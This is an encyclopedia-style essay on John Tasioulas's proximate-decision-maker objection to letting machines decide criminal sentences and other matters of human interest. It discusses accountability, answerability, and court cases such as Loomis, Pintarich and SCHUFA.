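# Can Machines Be Accountable for Judgements about Human Interests? The Proximate-Decision-Maker Objection

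## The objection and what it claims

The proximate-decision-maker objection is an argument in the ethics of artificial intelligence about what people lose when a machine rather than a human being decides something important about them, such as how long an offender must spend in prison. The Oxford legal philosopher John Tasioulas raised it in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) as part of a wider case against judging AI by its results alone. Most complaints about automated decisions are that the machine is biased, makes mistakes, or handles unusual cases badly, and better engineering could in principle fix those problems. This objection would still apply to a machine that sentenced offenders more fairly and consistently than any human judge, because it concerns who makes the decision and whether they can answer for it.

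The proximate decision-maker is whoever or whatever settles the particular case. The distal decision-makers are the people and bodies that designed, bought, authorised or deployed the decision process. When a judge passes sentence, the judge is the proximate decision-maker and the legislature that wrote the sentencing law is a distal one. A machine can replace the judge as proximate decision-maker while many people remain as distal decision-makers.

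### How machines take part in decisions about people

The simplest systems apply rules that people wrote in advance. A pension program, for example, might use a formula to calculate a claimant's pension from their age and contributions. Tasioulas (2019), in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, calls algorithms like this "top-down" and gives the preparation of income tax forms as an example. These algorithms are highly predictable, since anyone who has the rules and the facts can work out the result beforehand.

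Statistical systems get their rules from data. A learning algorithm searches records of past cases for patterns associated with some outcome and produces a model that scores each new case. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts have used in sentencing, estimates whether an offender will reoffend within two years. Tasioulas puts its accuracy at 70 per cent. He calls algorithms that revise themselves from experience "bottom-up". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out that when a score comes from machine learning, even an expert will typically not know what pattern the system found or how it found it.

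Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to text. In legal work they mostly do preparatory jobs. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the judge in charge of civil justice in England and Wales, lists case summaries, translations, chronologies and basic research among the things they do well. He adds that the products lawyers use for research can also answer the ultimate question in a dispute, the one the judge must decide.

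Any of these systems can advise a person who then decides, or can decide the case itself. COMPAS gives a score to a judge, who then passes sentence. In the English service Online Civil Money Claims, which Meliniotis (2026) describes in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, a defendant can admit a debt and ask for time to pay. An algorithm then orders the instalments, and a judge reconsiders the order only if a dissatisfied party asks. That algorithm is an autonomous machine in the sense that matters here, because it reaches a decision in a particular case without a human settling that case. When Tasioulas (2023) asks in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* whether AI tools could replace judges, he likewise means tools that issue legally binding decisions in individual cases, not tools that merely help.

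In practice, advising and deciding are hard to tell apart. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone. The system analyses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues. Formally, the system only assists. But Vos considers the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest problem in the area, because a machine produces its assistance much faster than a judge can check it. He also doubts that judges will spend much time checking once they trust the system. If a judge signs whatever the system produces, the judge is only formally the decision-maker.

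### The question Tasioulas asks

The 2022 essay mainly criticises a tendency Tasioulas sees among leading figures in AI and economics to treat ethics as optimisation, a search for whichever action best satisfies people's preferences. He thinks how results come about also matters ethically. With cancer, the most accurate diagnosis may be all-important, and it hardly matters whether a machine or a doctor produces it. He thinks who decides matters more in criminal sentencing. A "robot judge" might be less biased and less "noisy" than a human one (noise is unwanted variation, as when two judges punish the same crime differently), but using one appears to sacrifice reciprocity among fellow citizens. He also doubts that a machine-learning system could give a defendant intelligible reasons for sending him to prison.

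He adds that the point goes beyond explanation. He asks how it feels to contemplate a world in which "judgments that bear on our deepest interests and moral standing" have autonomous machines "at least as their proximate decision-makers". He says that these machines "do not have a share in human solidarity" and that nobody can hold them accountable the way one can a human judge.

The contrast with cancer diagnosis depends on the words "and moral standing". Tasioulas is content to leave diagnosis to the machine, though it bears on a patient's deepest interests at least as much as a prison sentence bears on an offender's. So the worry can't only be about how deep the interests are. Unlike diagnosis, sentencing also involves judging what someone did and what he deserves for it.

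The 2019 article, where Tasioulas first worked out the idea, is more explicit about scope. There the worry mainly concerns two sorts of decision: those that come from bottom-up algorithms, which nobody can reliably predict, and those that depend on a personal evaluation of the individual, "their merit, desert or entitlements". His examples are criminal sentencing, autonomous weapons, and long-term job seekers who may go months or years without a fellow human reading a single application. These examples suggest that a decision need not be of both sorts. A weapon that picks out an enemy soldier does not assess what the soldier deserves, so it presumably belongs on the list because it is unpredictable and the stakes are life and death.

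A remark about bail in the same article fits the emphasis on evaluation. Predictions of reoffending have a better claim to settle bail than to settle a sentence, Tasioulas suggests, because a bail decision carries nothing like the same moral opprobrium. (He does not think that bail is pure prediction either. In 2022 he criticises writers who treat it that way for leaving out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants.)

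It is less obvious why unpredictability should matter. One explanation is that if written rules fix every result in advance, the people who wrote them have in effect decided the cases, whereas an unpredictable system leaves more for the machine to decide. Tasioulas makes a similar point about legal responsibility. He finds a compelling case for holding manufacturers, owners or users responsible when a system's behaviour is highly predictable. By 2023 he had loosened the objection's restriction to unpredictable systems. He thinks that if a court used an old-fashioned expert system whose rules anyone could state in plain language, this might deal with the problem of explanation, but the machine would still be unable to answer for its decisions. If he is right, the objection also covers predictable machines, at least in court.

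### The argument in steps

A question about how something feels is not yet an argument, and people have had bad feelings about plenty of harmless machines. Tasioulas imagines a sceptic who suspects "nostalgia masquerading as an ethical qualm". His reply is that decisions about life and liberty are so significant that "something of value is lost" unless an agent who can take responsibility makes them, and for us that agent is typically a human being. He does not set this out as a series of premises. The following is a reconstruction from the three works:

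1. Autonomous machines settle some cases that touch people's deepest interests.
2. It is valuable, whatever the outcome, that the one who decides shares in human solidarity with the person whose case it is.
3. It is valuable, whatever the outcome, that the one who decides can answer for this very decision.
4. Machines neither share in human solidarity nor answer for their decisions.
5. The answerability of the people behind the machine is no substitute.
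6. So when a machine settles such a case, something of value is lost.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that is truer of some fields than others. Employers use software that rejects applicants without a human reading their applications. In an earlier lecture, the *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos said that AI already decides many administrative matters, such as the amount of a pension or social security benefit. For prison sentences, the central example, the premise is closer to a hypothesis, because the Chinese criminal sentencing system that Vos mentions in 2026 keeps a human in the loop.

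Vos also said in the earlier lecture that people generally do not object to machines setting benefits. This is awkward for the objection, because the 2019 list includes entitlements. Perhaps the objection can distinguish between two things a welfare office does. Calculating a payment from a formula does not require evaluating anyone as a person, but deciding that a claimant has not tried hard enough to find work does. An automated refusal on that ground would look much more like an automated criminal sentence.

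Premises 2 and 3 make the main moral claims, and the controversial part of each is the phrase "whatever the outcome". The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas argues against, holds that the result matters, not the process. On that view, a judge's sense of responsibility is useful because it tends to produce good judgments, and a machine that produced better ones without it would leave nobody worse off. Tasioulas replies with the case of a litigant who loses, thinks the ruling wrong, and still values that the judge considered the law and took responsibility for the decision. This case is decent evidence for premise 3 but gives little support to premise 2, which relies instead on David Wiggins's idea that a shared human nature underlies our refusal to treat one another as mere tools.

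The conclusion needs only one of premises 2 and 3. A reader who finds solidarity too vague to assess can drop premise 2 and rely on answerability, while one who thinks that judges hardly ever answer for anything in practice can drop premise 3 and rely on solidarity. The objection fails only if premises 2 and 3 both fail, or if premise 4 does. Tasioulas defends the answerability part of premise 4 on the ground that a machine cannot stand back from its options, weigh the reasons and commit itself to one option. He applies this claim to current systems and to the more general ones that AI researchers anticipate.

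An obvious reply to premise 5 is that there are always people to call to account, since somebody chose the training data and somebody signed the contract. Tasioulas accepts this point and calls it "vitally important", but he argues that those people answer for the system as a whole, to everyone it affects, while a judge answers to one person for one decision. Premise 5 covers only accountability, though. A defender of machine sentencing could make a parallel reply that citizens who set up a fair system out of concern for offenders express their solidarity through it. The argument as it stands has no premise that rules out this second reply.

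### From a loss to a prohibition

The conclusion that something of value is lost does not imply that only humans may make such decisions. People often give up one valuable thing for another, and a machine that cut years of delay or removed racial bias from sentencing would bring substantial benefits in return. To justify a prohibition, the argument needs a further premise, either that the loss outweighs the machine's benefits or that the person affected has a right that those benefits cannot override.

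Tasioulas does not supply that premise. In his 2023 chapter, he says explicitly that considerations about process do not by themselves show that AI tools can never properly replace human judges. In 2019 he left open whether the human factor is one reason among others or amounts to an obligation, perhaps even a human right.

Other writers argue for the stronger conclusion. Meliniotis, writing about construction disputes, makes a responsible human author a condition that any decision must meet before the state may enforce it. A machine could be cleverer and more accurate than every human tribunal and still fail that condition. This argument avoids the weighing but depends on a bolder claim about what adjudication is. *AI in the Courtroom* argues for keeping human judges at the core of the judicial process on grounds of human dignity, which it takes to include protection from dehumanisation.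 Vos opposes judicial decisions by machines unless the parties give fully informed consent, a position that treats the human judge as something people may waive. Judges themselves seem to favour restriction. In her *Commentary On John Tasioulas*, for the Australian Academy of Law, Justice Kristina Stern reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI cannot and should not, at least for now, replace judicial decision-making.

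### An example: sentencing a burglar

An invented case helps to keep these claims apart. A man has pleaded guilty to a burglary. The law allows any sentence from 12 to 24 months, and the reasons in the case (what he took, his record, how sorry he is) support every sentence in that range without singling one out. Philosophers call choices like these rationally eligible options. Suppose that he gets 18 months in each of three versions:

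- (a) A judge hears the case and decides on 18 months.
- (b) A judge hears the case, sees a machine's recommendation of 18 months, and passes that sentence.
- (c) A machine fixes the sentence at 18 months, and the burglar has a right of appeal to a human judge.

The outcome is the same in every version, so if the burglar has a complaint in one that he lacks in another, it must be about how the decision was made. No single sentence within the range is the correct one, so a machine choosing within it can be more consistent than the judge from one burglar to the next, but not more accurate.

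Version (a) gives the burglar what premises 2 and 3 describe, or at least a chance of it, since a judge can be tired or barely listening. Whether version (b) does so depends on facts that the record of the hearing may not show. A judge who had already settled on 18 months, or who tested the recommendation against her own view of the case, can answer for the sentence much as in (a). If she would have passed whatever sentence the machine proposed, the burglar's position is closer to (c), although he does not know it.

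In (c) the machine is the proximate decision-maker, as in the money claims service, and the objection applies to it directly. The right of appeal is only a partial answer, because it involves a human being only if the burglar uses it, and the result then depends on the appeal judge's powers. If she can sentence him afresh, a human decides his sentence. If she can only correct errors, she will find none, because 18 months is within the lawful range, and the machine's choice of 18 over 14 or 22 will stand even though no person made it.

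## The proximate decision-maker

To settle a case is to determine which of the results still possible will occur. The law allows the burglar any sentence from 12 to 24 months, so the proximate decision-maker is whoever or whatever sets the sentence at 18 months. In version (a), where a judge decides without help, this is clearly the judge. Version (b), where a judge passes the sentence that a machine recommended, is harder, and a general test would help. The test could be based on the last causal step, formal authority, or real discretion over the case.

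### Possible tests

On the last-causal-step test, the proximate decision-maker is whoever performs the final act before the decision takes effect, as the word "proximate", meaning nearest, suggests. But after a judge pronounces a sentence, a clerk enters it in the court record and a prison officer locks the cell door, and neither decides anything. We could count only the last act that makes the sentence legally binding, but then we are asking who has formal authority.

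The formal-authority test treats whoever has the legal power to decide as the decision-maker. It is easy to apply, but a legislature can change the answer without changing how anyone handles a case. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case about a computer-generated tax letter, Justice Kerr mentions an Australian statute on business names that treats a computer program's decisions as those of a government agency. If a similar statute covered version (c), where a machine fixes the sentence, the court would formally be the decision-maker even if no judge had opened the file. The objection is about what happens to the burglar, so redrafting a statute can't be enough to answer it.

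On the real-discretion test, the proximate decision-maker is the one whose assessment of the case determines which of the open results occurs. "Assessment" must include a machine's scoring of a file, because otherwise no machine could be a proximate decision-maker. In version (b), the judge is therefore the proximate decision-maker if she would have imposed 18 months whatever the machine recommended. If she would have followed any recommendation, the machine is the proximate decision-maker.

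Many judges would fall somewhere in between. One might check each recommendation conscientiously for mistakes. She would reject 30 months, because the law does not allow it, and she would reject a sentence based on another man's criminal record. But the reasons in the case support every sentence in the range, so she would find nothing wrong with 14 months or 22. The machine has therefore chosen among the sentences she would accept. To make that choice herself, she needs to decide what this burglar should get, as well as whether the recommendation is defensible.

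A judge can take advice and still be the one who decides. If she was inclined towards 16 months and the machine points out a previous burglary that she had overlooked, she may move to 18 and the decision is still hers, because she understood and accepted the reason for the change. What she would have done with a different recommendation is therefore good evidence of who decided, but it doesn't define who decided.

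| Test | (a) Judge alone | (b) Judge with a recommendation | (c) Machine, with a right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last causal step | Clerk or prison officer | Clerk or prison officer | Clerk or prison officer |
| Formal authority | Judge | Judge | Whoever the statute names |
| Real discretion | Judge | Judge or machine, depending on how she uses the recommendation | Machine, unless an appeal judge sentences afresh |

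Identifying the proximate decision-maker by the last causal step gives the same answer every time, and identifying them by formal authority doesn't separate a thoughtful judge from one who signs anything. Real discretion fits the objection best, although it is a matter of degree and hard to observe from outside.

### How courts have answered

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is about a real version of (b). Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness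 of the crime, his history under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis argued that using the assessment this way violated his right to due process, partly because he could not check how COMPAS had calculated his scores. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

The court upheld the sentence. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's majority opinion permits judges to consider a COMPAS score but not to use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may use it to assess whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, if it is not the deciding factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The majority found that the score had not been the deciding factor for Loomis. The trial judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without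 COMPAS.

This is close to the real-discretion test, since it asks whether the judge's own assessment was enough to produce the result. But the evidence that the test was met is weak. It came from the trial judge, at a hearing held because Loomis had challenged the sentence, and a judge who had relied on the score might well have sincerely said the same thing. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurrence to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record, which would at least provide evidence from the time of sentencing.

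It is also unclear how much the score is allowed to influence the sentence. If it only confirms what the judge already thinks, it makes no difference, but if it tips a close case, it looks determinative. The law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will make an offender much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison, whatever warnings come with it.

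In *Pintarich*, the question was whether there had been a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. After speaking to both men, a tax officer entered information into a "template bulk issue letter", and a computer system produced and sent the letter. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, described as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and refused to waive more than a very small part of the interest.

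The officer testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain why it mentioned interest. He had never decided whether to waive the interest, because he wrongly thought he lacked the authority. According to Accountants Daily, the system did not let him customise the letter's text.

The Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with his reading of the letter but held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion, so there was no decision. As The Tax Institute (2018) reported, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

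Justice Kerr dissented. An authorised officer doing his ordinary job had sent out what anyone would take to be a decision, and Kerr did not think the office could disown it just because the officer had intended something else. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. He also warned that the expectation that a human mental process lies behind every decision may be becoming "an artefact of the past", since several Australian government departments already rely on automated systems for bulk decisions.

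The computer in *Pintarich* filled in a form letter and did not evaluate anybody's application, so the case is closer to one about a misprint than to version (c). Still, the majority's rule, that nothing counts as a decision unless a human mind has reached a conclusion, protected the tax office at the expense of the taxpayer. That is awkward for anyone who finds the proximate-decision-maker objection attractive, because they might otherwise welcome the rule. If an agency may say that a machine's output was never a decision, it can abandon the output whenever that is convenient. Kerr's approach would at least hold the agency to what its systems send out, although it wouldn't supply a person who had thought about the case.

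In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, 2023), the European Union's Court of Justice considered the opposite problem, an output that its producer said was not a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. They worried that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

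The Wisconsin and European courts both considered how much the score influenced the outcome, but they treated heavy reliance on it differently. In Wisconsin, a judge who lets the score determine the sentence has made an error, but the sentence is still the judge's. In *SCHUFA*, heavy reliance makes the score itself the decision. If a judge in version (b) signs whatever the machine recommends, the European approach would treat the recommendation as the decision. This seems to me the more realistic description, though *SCHUFA* interprets one provision of data protection law and isn't about criminal courts.

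### The people behind the machine

The main reply to the objection is that the people who designed and deployed the machine remain answerable. Tasioulas accepts this but contrasts their diffuse answerability for a whole system with that of a judge, who takes responsibility for a particular decision and answers for it to the person it affects. He claims that a valuable kind of responsibility is missing when a machine decides, not that nobody is responsible.

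Suppose that the burglar in version (c) asks the justice minister why he got 18 months rather than 14. The minister can explain why the government adopted the system, how well it did in trials, and what will happen if it turns out to be faulty, but can do all this without having a view about the burglary. The minister could form a view by reading the file, and might then agree that 18 months is right. But that would be doing the judge's job after the event, and a minister who could also change the sentence would have become the proximate decision-maker. So it seems that the people behind the machine can't be answerable in the way a judge is without doing the judge's job themselves.

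I think this shows that the two kinds of answerability are distinct. It doesn't yet show that we should mind losing one of them, because we already accept many decisions that nobody stands behind in the way Tasioulas describes.

### Mandatory sentences and triage guidelines

Suppose the legislature fixes a sentence of 18 months for every burglary of this kind. The judge has no say over the length and can only tell the burglar that the statute requires it. The legislators answer for the statute, but they answer to everyone, and none of them has considered this burglar's case. That looks like the diffuse answerability that Tasioulas finds insufficient. If so, anyone who accepts mandatory sentences needs to explain why they would reject the machine.

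One response is that mandatory sentences share the machine's defect. Many people object to them because they prevent judges from responding to the individual offender. Tasioulas claims only that something of value is lost when a machine decides, and he could say the same about a mandatory sentence while accepting that the loss is sometimes justified.

But legislators knowingly chose the mandatory sentence of 18 months for burglaries like this one, and the burglar could have looked it up before he broke in. Nobody chose that number when a learning system produces it, because the designers chose only a method and some data, and the system arrived at 18 months when it processed the file.

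A person can own a result either by choosing it for a kind of case, as the legislators do, or by choosing it for a particular case, as the judge does in version (a). No one owns a learning system's sentence in either way. That is a reason to think it worse than a mandatory sentence, even though the people responsible for both are distal decision-makers.

The same reasoning suggests that some machines are not much worse. If the legislature published a complete table of sentences and a simple program looked up the right row, the legislators would be as accountable for the result as they are for a mandatory sentence. This supports Tasioulas's emphasis on unpredictable systems in his 2019 article more than his later extension of the objection to machines whose rules anyone can state. He could reply that a judge who applies a mandatory sentence still commits herself to the claim that the law covers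 the case, while a program makes no such commitment. That difference matters when the facts are in dispute or it is unclear whether an unlocked shed counts as a building, but much less when the burglar has admitted everything and only one row of the table fits.

Alrawashdeh (2023) raises a similar question in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* with the case of a young woman who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's triage guideline treats women of her age as low-risk for heart problems, so the nurse places her low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh argues that if the guideline was flawed, the people who wrote it are responsible and the nurse is not, because he did his job correctly. She calls the nurse's decision "derivative" because it implements an earlier decision, the guideline, which she calls "original".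 On her view, computers may make derivative decisions, provided that a person is willing to take responsibility for them, but only moral agents should make original ones.

Oddly, Alrawashdeh classifies judges as makers of derivative decisions, because their job is to implement existing law. On its own, this would let a machine sentence the burglar. But she also says that many decisions are mixtures, and his sentence is a good example. The requirement to stay between 12 and 24 months is derivative, while the choice of 18 months within that range doesn't implement anyone's earlier decision. Her distinction then supports much the same conclusion as the real-discretion test, that the more the rules leave open, the less the person who wrote them can answer for the result.

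The nurse can't answer for the policy on chest pain, but he can answer for how he applied it to the woman, including whether he listened properly and recorded her symptoms correctly. A machine applying the same guideline could not answer for these things. The woman's loss seems real but small, and most patients would presumably accept it if the machine made fewer recording mistakes. Triage also resembles the medical diagnoses that Tasioulas is content to leave to machines, because placing someone low in a queue is not a judgement about what she deserves. The example is therefore a weaker test of his rejoinder than the mandatory sentence.

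The comparison changes if the hospital replaces the guideline with a system that learns from past admissions. The hospital chooses the aim, perhaps to minimise deaths in the waiting room, and the system finds its own pattern linking age, sex and symptoms to risk. If that pattern puts young women with chest pain at the back of the queue, no one decided that it should. The hospital can still answer for using the system and for failing to notice the pattern. But because it never chose to put those women last, it can't explain that choice as the people who wrote the guideline could have explained theirs.

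### Whose proxy is the machine?

The reply that people remain answerable leaves open which people. Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that can't bear responsibility acts on behalf of a human, but it is often unclear which one. It may be a proxy for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the person it replaces, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls many cases at once. In sentencing, the judge would be the low-level agent, and the legislature, the ministry and the software company would be high-level agents.

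Thoma argues that this makes a practical difference whenever outcomes are uncertain. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The second option saves more people on average (1.5 rather than 1), but Thoma thinks a human coordinator who prefers to save one person for certain is neither irrational nor immoral.

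Now suppose somebody has to set a policy for a hundred independent choices of this sort. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. At this scale, caution looks unreasonable. So a machine may play safe if it acts for the coordinator but should gamble if it acts for the designer, and it cannot do both.

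Thoma does not discuss sentencing, but it is easy to construct a parallel. Suppose that sending the burglar to prison would certainly prevent one further burglary, while a treatment programme has an even chance of preventing three and otherwise prevents none. A judge with this one man in front of her could reasonably choose prison. A ministry that sets the policy for a hundred such men has a strong reason to choose the programme. (Real sentences also depend on what offenders deserve, which I leave out here.)

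This adds to Tasioulas's rejoinder. The people behind the machine answer to a larger group than the judge does, and they may also have different reasons to give. The ministry's reason for the burglar's sentence is that the policy works best over a hundred cases. That may be an excellent reason, but a different sentence might still be reasonable for the burglar if his case is considered alone.

It also raises a problem for the popular idea that designers and users simply share responsibility. Thoma thinks there is something unfair about blaming designers for the extra deaths that result from cautious choices suited to users, or blaming users for gambles they would never have endorsed. She adds that users often feel responsible because they are closer to the harm, which is a considerable burden for someone who had no control over the design. A judge in version (b) who signs recommendations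 built around a ministry's aims could easily end up in this position.

A defender of machine sentencing can use the same example, because the high-level policy very probably prevents more burglaries than the judge's caution does, and those burglaries have victims. Thoma does not claim that the low-level perspective should always take priority, but she points out that the high-level one gives governments and technology companies control over choices that many separate people used to make. At present, different judges choose different sentences between 12 and 24 months, and each answers for her own cases. If one system chose for all of them, the few people who set it up would have more influence over burglars' sentences than any judge has now, without having to meet any of the burglars.

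## Accountability and the giving of reasons

### Kinds of responsibility

When people say that a judge is responsible for a sentence, they may mean several things, and replacing her with a machine does not affect them all equally. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued that a full theory must also treat answerability as a separate kind of responsibility. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. Lawyers add liability, a duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, which can arise without fault.

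Suppose the burglar gets 22 months instead of 18 because the judge counts a conviction that belongs to another man with the same name. The mistake is attributable to her if it reflects something about her, such as habitual carelessness, but not if a clerk put the wrong page in the file and it looked convincing. Either way she is answerable for it, since the burglar's lawyer can reasonably ask why she believed the conviction was his and why she thought it worth four months. Whether she is accountable in Shoemaker's sense depends on how she treated the burglar. If he protested that the conviction wasn't his and she ignored him, he has reason to resent it, but if she was careful and the file misled her, she has shown him no disrespect. Liability is separate, since the state might have to compensate him for the extra months even if nobody was at fault, and the official who authorises the payment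 need not know anything about the sentence.

Angela Smith (2012) rejects Shoemaker's division and defends a unified account of responsibility in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. The objection to machine judges does not depend on which of them is right, because on either view it makes sense to ask whether anyone made a particular judgement and can defend it.

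Political scientists use "accountability" in a more institutional sense. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls the explaining and justifying "answerability". In this sense accountability includes answerability, whereas Shoemaker treats them as separate kinds of responsibility. Bovens's sense suits judges better, because they hold a public office with set procedures for questioning what they do.

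The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives an everyday example of such a relationship in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. A bank's adviser refuses someone a loan, the applicant asks why, and if the reasons are poor, the applicant complains to the adviser's supervisor or to a regulator. The applicant can ask for reasons, but only the supervisor and the regulator can take action against the adviser. A judge is in a similar position. The burglar's lawyer can argue with her before she passes sentence, and she gives the burglar her reasons in open court, but he can't question her afterwards or penalise her. An appeal court can examine her reasons and change the sentence, though this affects the burglar much more than the judge.

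By Bovens's definition, a minister who introduces a sentencing machine may well be more accountable than the judges it replaces. A parliament can summon the minister, question her for hours and force her out of office. That doesn't answer the objection, which is about whether anyone takes responsibility for the burglar's particular sentence.

### The judge's three commitments

Tasioulas explains a judge's answerability through the commitments she makes. He calls the capacity to stand back, weigh reasons and commit oneself "rational autonomy", and thinks that a judge exercises it at three levels:

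1. She commits herself to following the law, as a set of standards that give both her and the litigants reasons to act.
2. She commits herself to making her decisions match the law, as a general matter and in each case.
3. She commits herself to this particular decision, as one that accords with the law.

A judge could have some of these commitments without the others. She might respect the law in her own life but think that judges may quietly depart from it to reach a popular result. Or she might be determined to apply the law faithfully but still sign a colleague's draft order without considering whether it is right. She would then have made no commitment to the decision itself, which is the commitment that matters most to the litigant.

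Tasioulas argues that because a judge can make these commitments, she can take responsibility for her decision, and the litigants and the community in whose name she acts can regard her as answerable for it. His claim that machines can't make commitments needs a separate argument.

His account is mainly about appellate judges, who work out what the law says about a given set of facts. Sentencing requires something more, because 14 months for the burglary would be just as lawful as 18. A judge who chooses 18 also commits herself to the view that this is what the man should get. Her answerability arguably matters more here than in an appeal on a point of law, because a losing appellant can check the ruling against the statute, but the burglar cannot learn from the statute why he got 18 months rather than 14.

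Tasioulas's main evidence that answerability is valuable in itself is the litigant who loses but still values having a responsible judge. He adds that some litigants want their day in court even though they expect to lose. There are other explanations. These litigants may overestimate their chances, want to tell their story in public, or value a responsible judge only because responsible judges make fewer mistakes.

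He quotes a remark from the psychologist Mandeep Dhami that helps a little with the last of these. She reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. But she describes them as wanting "that human touch", which could mean that they hope for sympathy rather than that they want someone to take responsibility. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm.

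Suppose two human judges would each give the burglar 18 months. One has read his file and will explain the sentence to him. The other will open a sealed envelope and read out a figure written by a reliable expert, without knowing how the expert reached it. Most people in the burglar's position would presumably choose the judge who explains, and they couldn't be choosing her for a better result or because she is human. This supports Tasioulas, although it doesn't show how many extra months in prison anyone should accept in exchange for an explanation.

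### Responsibility as a means to good results

Because Volokh (2019) focuses on results, *Chief Justice Robots* treats a judge's oath of office and reputation for integrity, like her sense of responsibility, as only "means to an end". The paper is partly a reply to Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen's *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, which argues that the oath offers the best constitutional ground for challenging an AI judge. American federal judges swear to do equal right to the poor and to the rich. Neither divine judgement nor personal honour would move a machine, but Volokh thinks the lack of an oath shouldn't matter if programming makes the machine impartial and tests confirm that it is.

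Volokh also thinks that people rely on a judge's conscience partly because they have little else to go on. Courts are too busy to write a full opinion on every motion, so judges often issue one-line rulings, and the parties have to trust that an honourable person exercised her discretion properly. Nobody has reason to trust a machine's character, so Volokh expects that people would demand written justifications from it more often than they do from judges. If he is right, litigants might receive more reasons from machines than they now do from judges.

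Volokh denies that caring about results commits him to a utilitarian view of which results are good. He compares choosing a judge to hiring in a philosophy department. Kantians, who think that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, could still sensibly ask which hiring process will get them the best Kantians. In the same way, a panel of Kantians could choose the machine whose decisions they consider most just. But this works only if everything that matters about judging shows up in the decisions. The department presumably wants colleagues who mean what they write, so it would not be satisfied with someone who wrote excellent Kantian articles without believing them.

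Volokh comes close to this problem when he discusses sincerity. People would condemn a judge who admitted choosing a result to please voters before an election. If only results matter, the explanation is that a judge with this motive will eventually decide a case badly. It is harder to explain why a litigant should feel wronged when the popular result was also correct. He got the decision he was entitled to, but the judge made it for reasons that had nothing to do with him. A machine with no career to advance would not treat him this way, but Volokh concedes that it would also have no real views and so could not be sincere.

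### Greco on judicial power

The criminal law scholar Luís Greco reaches a much stronger conclusion than Tasioulas in his book *Poder de julgar sem responsabilidade de julgador* (2020), roughly "the power to judge without a judge's responsibility". In an English version, *Judicial Power Without Judicial Responsibility*, he answers a reluctant "yes" to whether robot judges are possible and a strict "no" to whether they are permissible. He grants that a machine could make good decisions, and he doubts that existing constitutional or European law decisively rules out robot judges. He objects that law connects power with responsibility, so whoever has the power to send people to prison must be responsible for using it, and that a machine can't meet this requirement because it isn't responsible for anything.

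Greco then considers who might be responsible in the machine's place. Florio (2024), in *Predictive Justice in Criminal Matters*, gives a sympathetic account of his answers. Greco rejects programmers because teams with changing members write large programs, and probably nobody on such a team understands the whole program. If one programmer did control a system that a whole country used, she would in effect judge every case and have far more power than any judge should. Greco also rejects the state, because he thinks its authority comes from responsible individuals. He rejects software companies and the machines themselves too.

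The defendant is the most difficult candidate. A member of an oppressed minority may expect prejudice from human judges and see the machine as the only chance of an impartial decision. Refusing then seems harsh. Greco replies that this consent is coerced, because it comes from fear, and that at most it justifies the machine as an emergency "plan B". A country should not institutionalize that plan, Greco argues, because doing so would distract everyone from getting fair human judges. This seems right about what a country should aim for, but it offers little to a defendant whose trial will take place before such judges are available.

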